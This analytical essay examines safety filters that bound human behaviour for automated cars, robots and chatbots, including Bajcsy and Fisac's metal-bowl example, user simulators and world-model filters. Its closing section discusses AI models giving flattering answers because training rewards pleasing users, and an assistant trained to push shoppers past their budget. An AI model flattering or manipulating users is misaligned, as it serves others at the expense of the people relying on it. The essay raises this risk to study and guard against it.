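One reason bounds fail to carry over is what Bokkasam and colleagues call rolling behaviour, in which pedestrians hesitate, stop or change direction after they have started to cross. Drivers in Toronto typically yield, so people who step off the kerb usually keep going. A bound that excludes turning back might fit the Toronto recordings well but fail in South Asia.

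The difference also suggests that automated vehicles might themselves change how pedestrians behave. If cars that always yield replaced drivers who rarely do, pedestrians might stop hesitating and walk straight across. Comparing two cities can't establish this, because they differ in many other ways. A better test would follow the same pedestrians before and after the cars arrive.

Differences between groups within a city can matter just as much. Suppose a bound covers 96% of adults but only 60% of children, and children are 3% of the pedestrians. Overall coverage is still about 95%, so a test that reports only the total would not reveal the problem. Bokkasam and colleagues label children walking with an adult as a separate movement pattern, but they break down their results by lighting, visibility, traffic signals and interaction with the car, not by age. Westny and colleagues' overview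 of the 24 datasets lists broad types of road user, but not age or disability.

Children and disabled people may also not show the cues that a model learned from other people. For example, some crossing models use body posture, and one that relies on leg movement would get little information from a wheelchair user. Koschi and Althoff found on their Munich drives that cyclists also cause problems for rule-based bounds.

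A bound on human behaviour can also fail when a robot moves to a new workplace. Warehouse staff who have learned to step aside for a robot may stay within a narrow bound every day. In a hospital, the same robot will meet visitors who have had no training, patients who cannot step aside and nurses who sometimes run. The robot's brakes work as well as before, so a test of the machine alone would not reveal that the bound no longer holds.

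### Detecting unfamiliar situations

If no bound holds everywhere, the machine can try to recognise an unfamiliar situation and switch to a wider bound. Several methods already described do this. Li and colleagues' software uses physical limits when an action fits none of its driving modes, and Chakraborty and colleagues' monitor widens its sets when forecasts start to go wrong.

Uber's software also had a category for objects it could not recognise, "other", but it assumed that anything in this category would not move, which is the narrowest bound possible. The software's repeated reclassification of the woman was another sign that something was wrong, and each change made it discard its record of her movement. The car was about 100 m away when the software first classified her as "other", so switching to the 2 m/s bound then would have left plenty of room to stop.

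This bound, like any that widens while the car is moving, can widen too late. Engineers can limit the car's speed so that it could always handle the wider bound, but this loses much of the tight bound's benefit.

A sensitive detector also raises many false alarms. Suppose 1% of encounters are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of familiar ones. It will raise an alarm in 5.9% of encounters, and only about one alarm in six will be justified. Engineers will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive. Uber told investigators that it had delayed emergency braking by a second because it feared false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. After removing the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

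When the detector misses an unfamiliar situation, the machine carries on with the tight bound at its usual speed. In the example, it misses 5% of the 1% of encounters that are unfamiliar. If people leave the tight bound in 20% of those, the proof fails once in

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.2} = 10{,}000$$

encounters. Reducing this to one in 10⁸ would require a detector that misses only one unfamiliar situation in 200,000. To be 95% confident of that, engineers would have to test it on about 600,000 unfamiliar situations without a single miss. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar situation in the test.

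Misses are also likely to be concentrated in scenes that look normal. A detector that compares new scenes with recorded ones should flag a carnival parade, but it is much less likely to flag an ordinary-looking pedestrian at the kerb who has just seen a friend across the road. Hu's classifier for unreliable inferences had a similar weakness, since nearly all the failures that remained after it rejected doubtful situations still involved a wrong inference.

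A separate braking system can reduce the harm from a miss if it does not depend on the same predictions. The Volvo in Tempe had one, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But the system started braking only 1.4 s before the expected impact, when it could rely on her position and movement without knowing where she wanted to go.

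## Generative models as predictors of human action

A ball rolling into the road rarely appears in driving logs but is common in stories, safety leaflets and driving lessons. Language models train on such text, so they can already predict that a child may follow the ball. Bajcsy and Fisac propose using this knowledge to supply the context-aware bounds that the three older families of predictors struggle to provide. A generative model, which is trained to produce text, images or movements like those in its training data, would predict what a person might do. Control-theoretic methods would then check whether any of those actions leads to harm.

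The proposal also extends safety filters to machines that have no physical contact with people, such as chatbots. A chatbot's advice can lead to an injury or a ruinous investment, depending on what the user does with it.

### The metal bowl

In Bajcsy and Fisac's main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot could suggest microwaving the food in a bowl. A content filter would not block this suggestion, but the child may pick a metal bowl, which can spark and start a fire. A safe chatbot would anticipate this and specify a microwave-safe bowl.

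To decide which sentences are safe, Bajcsy and Fisac use the same kind of game as for cars, played over the machine's internal state $z$. For a chatbot, $z$ is the list of numbers that a language model computes from the conversation so far. In shortened notation, the value function satisfies

$$V(z)=\max_{a^{AI}}\;\min_{a^{H}\in\hat{\mathcal A}^{H}(z)}\;\min\big\{\ell(z),\;V\big(f(z,a^{AI},a^{H})\big)\big\}.$$

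The chatbot's action $a^{AI}$ is its next sentence. The user's action $a^{H}$ can be a reply or something outside the conversation, such as a purchase. The function $f$ updates the internal state after both have acted, and the margin $\ell$ is negative when the model assesses that the user may have come to harm. For the bowl, the calculation might go as follows:

1. The chatbot's first draft tells the child to pour popcorn kernels into a bowl and microwave it.
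2. The bound includes using a metal bowl, because nothing in the conversation suggests that the child knows the danger.
3. That action could start a fire, so the filter rejects the draft.
4. The second draft tells the child to use a microwave-safe bowl and never a metal one. The designer has assumed that people do not knowingly do harmful things, so the bound now excludes the metal bowl.
5. None of the remaining actions leads to harm, and the filter lets the sentence through.

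The fourth step is the most doubtful. The warning makes the child safe in the calculation only because the designer assumed that children understand warnings and act on them.

The game also requires the model to recognise harm. Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a child whose parents were out had microwaved popcorn in a covered bowl. When asked whether the child might have been harmed, GPT-4 listed an unsuitable bowl and trapped steam among the dangers. They present this as anecdotal evidence. The task was also easier than the filter's, which is to find the danger before the chatbot answers and without a hint that there is one.

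Some needs are specific to one person, such as avoiding a food that causes a severe allergic reaction. The user would have to state these needs, or the system would have to infer them. Two filters for robots already accept such requirements while the robot is running. *AnySafe* (2025) takes a picture of the situation to avoid, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes an instruction in words.

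### From samples to a bound

Sampling is the easiest way to get human actions from a generative model, but the samples mostly contain common actions. Suppose 2% of children would use a metal bowl, and the model predicts exactly that rate. There is still a 36% chance that a sample of 50 simulated children includes none who would. For a 99% chance of including at least one, the filter needs 228 samples for each sentence it considers. For an action that one child in 10,000 would take, it needs about 46,000 per sentence.

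The model's estimate is unlikely to be right in any case, because users rarely tell a chatbot what their bowl is made of. Even a complete record of conversations would usually leave out the action that causes the fire.

As one remedy, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest prompting a language model with the assumptions of the operational design domain and sampling varied responses, including antagonistic ones. For example, an engineer could ask how a child who skips every second instruction would carry out a recipe. This should turn up dangerous actions with far fewer samples. But the engineer cannot tell from these samples how common each action is or whether the list is complete.

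A learned adversary searches more systematically. Reinforcement learning trains it to choose the most harmful human behaviour, while the machine learns to prevent that harm. Without restrictions, the adversary would choose behaviour that no real person would show, so it needs a plausibility test. Hu and colleagues' adversary for the Waymo recordings could deviate only slightly from forecasts that had a probability of at least 5%. *ECoSim* (2026), a traffic simulator, generates rare scenes by giving one road user the behaviour of another from a similar context. This keeps the behaviour realistic, but the simulator does not search for the most dangerous case.

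A probability threshold cannot be applied directly to individual replies in natural language. If a model gives each word of a 20-word reply a probability of 0.2, the whole reply has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. A 5% threshold would exclude every reply of that length, however ordinary, and keep only stock phrases such as "OK, done". The threshold has to apply to groups of replies with the same meaning, and someone has to define those groups, for example by separating replies that mention a metal bowl from those that mention a glass one.

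Engineers could also calibrate a set of samples against real replies. They might generate 100 replies for each of many past conversations, measure how far the real reply was from the nearest generated one, and widen the set until it covers 95% of real replies. This has the usual problem with conformal prediction when people react to the machine, and it also needs a measure of distance between sentences. "I used the glass bowl" and "I used the metal bowl" differ by one word, so a set wide enough to allow for ordinary variation in wording would probably include both.

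### Appropriate pessimism

Bajcsy and Fisac call for "appropriate pessimism", meaning a bound wide enough to be robust but not so wide that the machine becomes unduly cautious. For a car, designers can adjust pessimism by changing a number, such as the maximum braking rate. A bound that allows braking at up to 8 m/s² includes everything allowed by a 6 m/s² bound, and tyre grip sets an upper limit. Verbal replies have no such scale, so nobody can say whether "OK", "which bowl?" or silence is the most extreme response to a recipe.

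The widest possible bound is also less useful for a chatbot than for a car. A car that guards against everything a pedestrian can physically do can still stop. If a chatbot has to guard against everything a user could do, no sentence is safe, because the user could respond to any sentence, even a refusal, by putting metal in the microwave. $V$ is then negative in every state, and the filter can't separate good advice from bad. Designers could count only the harm that the chatbot makes more likely, but they would have to estimate what the user would have done without the chatbot.

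One workable approach is to order users by what they know and how carefully they act. The table shows whether the bound would include the metal bowl under four assumptions about the child.

| Assumed child | Before a warning | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about metal and is careful | No | No |
| Does not know, but follows advice | Yes | No |
| Skims or forgets advice | Yes | Yes |
| Wants to see sparks | Yes | Yes |

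Designers can choose how far down the table to go, which gives them something like the braking limit. A warning is enough if they stop at the second row, but if they include the third, the chatbot has to suggest food that needs no microwave or tell the child to wait for an adult. The right choice depends on how many users skim advice and how much harm a mistake would do, and it may differ between a six-year-old and a chef.

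The chatbot's own words are easier to score than people's reactions to them. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a classifier to define a toxic region and keep a small language model's output a set distance away from it. Their proof bounds what the model writes but not how anyone reacts to it. A similar classifier could score users' replies on a scale with a maximum and a minimum, but a worst-case prediction based on those scores would be only as good as the classifier.

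### Generated traffic

Traffic simulation has a widely used test of whether generated behaviour is realistic, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A simulator receives the start of a recorded scene and generates the next 8 s for up to 128 road users, in 32 different versions. *ECoSim* describes how the scoring works. For each of nine features, the evaluator checks how likely the real movement would be if the simulator's versions were the true distribution. The features cover three areas:

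- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning rate and change in turning rate.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions.
- **The map:** distance to the road edge, and leaving the road.

A weighted average combines the measures into a score from 0 to 1. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that collisions carry extra weight, and the 2025 version of the challenge also counts red-light violations. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a simulator based on explicit driving models, scored 0.653 on the 2024 test, below the best learned simulators.

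A high score is good evidence that a simulator reproduces ordinary traffic, but weak evidence that its samples would make a safe bound. Suppose 1% of drivers in some situation run a red light. Even a perfect simulator's 32 versions would contain no such driver 72% of the time, so including one does little to raise the score. The evaluator also scores each feature separately, so a simulator could get both speeds and distances right on average while rarely generating a fast car close to a pedestrian.

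Another problem is which road users are scored. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the challenge favours those recorded for long enough to be scored reliably, so someone who appears briefly between parked vans may be left out. The paper adds its own collision, off-road and traffic-violation rates for all moving road users.

*RLFTSim* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a simulator on the realism score itself. This is a sensible way to improve the score, but it does not reward accuracy in anything the score leaves out. Matching real traffic also conflicts with the requirements of a safety bound. A simulator that produces dangerous swerves ten times too often scores lower, but a bound only has to include the swerve in its set of possible actions.

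### Language models as stand-ins for users

Developers already use language models to simulate users when training and testing chatbots. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic these simulated users are. They gave 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, to 451 people and 31 language models. The people and the models all dealt with the same automated agent. The table compares people with one of the models, GPT-4o.

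| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated users also gave more information at once than people did and complained less when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

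These differences made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated users. A developer who relied on the most favourable simulator would expect 22% of tasks to fail, when the true figure was 36%. The direction of this error matters more for a safety bound than its size, because simulators tend to leave out angry, vague and impatient users.

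Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini simulate users more realistically by telling it how real users behave. On 50 tasks, some features became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They regard this as a small first experiment that does not rule out that better prompts could work. The human participants were playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

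Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured what simulators leave out. They compared 24 simulators with real users in conversations about coding and writing. A language model described how each user made requests, gave context and responded, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. If $\hat P(c)$ is the share of real users in group $c$ and $\hat Q(c)$ is the share of simulated ones, their measure of missing behaviour is

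$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,\hat Q)=\sum_{c}\hat P(c)\,\ln\frac{\hat P(c)}{\hat Q(c)}.$$

Comparing real users with other real users gave 0.025 for coding and 0.016 for writing. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with a score of about 0.26, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on writing, with about 0.48. These scores are about 10 and 30 times the real-user figures.

Even this measure barely reflects errors in predicting rare behaviour. If one user in 1,000 does something dangerous and the simulator produces it 100 times too rarely, the score rises by only $0.001\times\ln 100\approx 0.005$. A simulator could therefore score very well and still leave out dangerous behaviour such as that of the child with the metal bowl.

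Larger models were not consistently better in either study, and a simulator that did well in one could do badly in the other. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained specifically to imitate people, nearly matched the best models on coding but scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index. Engineers therefore need to test a simulator on the task they plan to use it for.

Training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at simulating users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) summarises a growing body of work that finds such models too predictable, cooperative and well organised to pass for users. In a preliminary test by Mehri and colleagues, a small model was closer to real users before this training than after it. They also found that two simulators with different habits came closer to real users when combined than either did alone.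 This is encouraging for bounds on human action, since adding a second simulator's samples to the set of predicted actions can only widen it.

### Recognising hazards

Bajcsy and Fisac's game needs a model of what counts as harm as well as a model of the person. Robots often have to judge what is harmful from camera images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes earlier work in which a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, updates the list of places a robot must avoid. A reachability calculation then determines how the robot can stay clear of them.

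*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robot models can detect when an ordinary movement becomes dangerous. The models take in images and instructions and control a robot directly. Each test pairs two scenes with the same objects, layout and required movements, but only one scene is hazardous. A robot that performs well in both has the motor skill but has failed to detect the danger. Across 51 tasks, models that were better at carrying out actions did not necessarily behave more safely. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests eight models of this type for physical safety and, separately, two others on reasoning about hazards.

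Language models can also judge danger badly when the scene is described to them in words. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested several models as safety filters for a simulated car that had to get past obstacles, giving them the car's position and the distances to obstacles as text. The car reached its goal safely in 39.5% of runs with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 31.7% with GPT-4o, compared with 85.2% for a filter with direct access to the simulator's state. The task requires working out whether a car can still turn in time, an ability that may improve at a different rate from the common knowledge needed to recognise that metal in a microwave is dangerous.

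### Filters for language models

Pandya and colleagues' own filter, ReGuard, did much better on the same driving task, with 77.3% of runs safe and successful. It is a small language model with about a billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on what happened to the car rather than on whether a sentence sounded safe. The training produced both a monitor and a fallback, and the same filter could protect larger models without retraining. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of training when engineers can run a system but have no equations for it, which is also the case for conversations.

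The monitor is still far from meeting the conditions of the safety filter theorem. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's own fallback went on to fail. The other 44% passed the check because the monitor overestimates how well the fallback can recover.

In the experiment closest to Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal, ReGuard acts as a passenger who can only give advice. Another language model plays either an ordinary driver or a stubborn one who listens only to advice that sounds urgent. When ReGuard gave advice only in situations it classified as dangerous, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with the ordinary driver and from 67.8% to 57.1% with the stubborn one. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so ReGuard only had to phrase it persuasively.

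ReGuard learned to influence one fixed simulated driver, in two versions. Its calculation does not take a minimum over a set of human actions, so it gives no protection against a driver who reacts differently. Language models imitate customers poorly, so the improvement might not carry over to real drivers.

### Filters for learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a robot's observations will change after each action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, run their safety analysis on the internal state of such a model. This lets a safety filter guard against failures that are easy to see but hard to write as equations, such as spilling a bag of sweets. They trained a world model on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm handling an open bag, including 150 in which it picked up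 the bag and spilled the contents. They then trained a classifier to recognise spills and used reinforcement learning to find the states from which a spill was unavoidable.

When the controller had learned a bad way of lifting the bag, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which fits a fall from 11 to 4 in 15 runs. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, failures fell from 18 to 10 in 50 runs. The method helps, but these failure rates are millions of times higher than the 10⁻⁸ that Cheng and colleagues ask for. Nakamura and colleagues point out that any assurance would hold only relative to the data used to build the world model and the classifier.

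A world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in situations its training data doesn't cover. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a model of a simulated car, trained on data in which the car never entered a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that a car entering the area would jump to a safe place that appeared in the data, so the safety filter treated the area as harmless. A model of people could make the same mistake by predicting that an upset user will soon behave like an average one. Zhou and colleagues' simulated users did tend to redirect the conversation politely where real people complained.

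Seo and colleagues train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure, so the robot avoids situations it cannot predict. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares recent predictions with what happened and assumes the worst case within the observed range of error. Both methods make the filter more cautious where the model is unreliable. But the second responds only after the model has made mistakes, which may be too late if a person's first surprising action is dangerous.

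A filter can also be too cautious because its internal state leaves out important information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this by grouping similar internal states and actions. If a group contains both safe and unsafe cases, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse them all to block the unsafe ones. The share of all safe cases that fall in these mixed groups, called the overlap, is the lowest share of safe actions the filter can refuse without letting an unsafe one through. For example, if 300 of 1,000 harmless conversations fall into groups that also contain a harmful one, the filter must refuse at least 30% of harmless conversations.

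In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of teaching a system about safety. A separate network trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap and refused the fewest safe actions. But no network can recover information missing from the observations. If the child has not said what the bowl is made of, a better internal state will not help the chatbot, so it has to ask.

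### Statistical assurance and shared errors

Bajcsy and Fisac concede that assurance will be only statistical, which is a serious limitation at the scale of chatbots. If one conversation in a million failed, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have 100 failures a week.

They expect assurances to improve as AI models become more capable. It is plausible that more capable models will recognise hazards better, and they may also be better at searching for dangerous human behaviour when asked to. But the evidence on simulated users shows that greater general ability did not reliably make a model more like a person.

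Another objection is that the predictor may miss the same dangers as the system it guards. Suppose a chatbot and the model that predicts its users each miss a danger in 1% of conversations. If half of their misses coincide, both miss the danger in one conversation in 200, 50 times as often as if the misses were independent. The two could easily be versions of the same model, and using a different company's model may not help much, since Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators behave alike.

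Pandya and colleagues found that a fallback can perform much worse when it is trained on flawed safety labels. They trained one fallback on correct labels for safe actions and another on labels from a language model. The car stayed safe and reached its goal in 81.9% of runs with the first fallback and 44.4% with the second.

The best reply is to train and test filters on records of what happened, which can reveal errors in a model's judgement. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) takes this approach for language models that operate software. It uses logs of past actions to bound the risk of irreversible harm, and the bound covers any controller that the filter admits. The researchers built a filter from a simple scripted agent's logs and then tested it with three language models. Logs of harm to people are harder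 to get, because a chatbot's records will seldom include later events such as a fire.

### Manipulation

A model that predicts how people respond to a sentence can also help someone choose a sentence to get the response they want. Bajcsy and Fisac raise this risk themselves, noting that current models already give flattering answers because training rewards them for pleasing users, and that a system able to plan further ahead could serve a third party at its users' expense.

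ReGuard is a harmless example of the mechanism. To prevent a crash, it learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capitals for the driver who responded only to urgency. In another of Pandya and colleagues' tests, the safety margin was a shopper's budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. A shop could reverse the sign of that margin and train an assistant to push spending as far above the budget as possible.

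Bajcsy and Fisac reply that a safety filter does not need to know which reaction is most likely, because it treats every plausible action the same. A list of everything a shopper might do is of little use for finding the most effective sales pitch. They add that a wide set of actions also protects people whose behaviour is unusual in the training data. Both points hold for the set itself. But engineers who derive the set from a generative model also have that model, which does predict which reactions are likely, and the set covers unusual people only if the model can generate their behaviour.

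They also propose securing the filter so that unauthorised parties cannot remove or alter it. This would stop an outsider from turning it against users, but the company that runs the chatbot could still do so unless regulators can inspect what the filter is trained to prevent. The company has the authority to change the filter and a commercial reason to do so.
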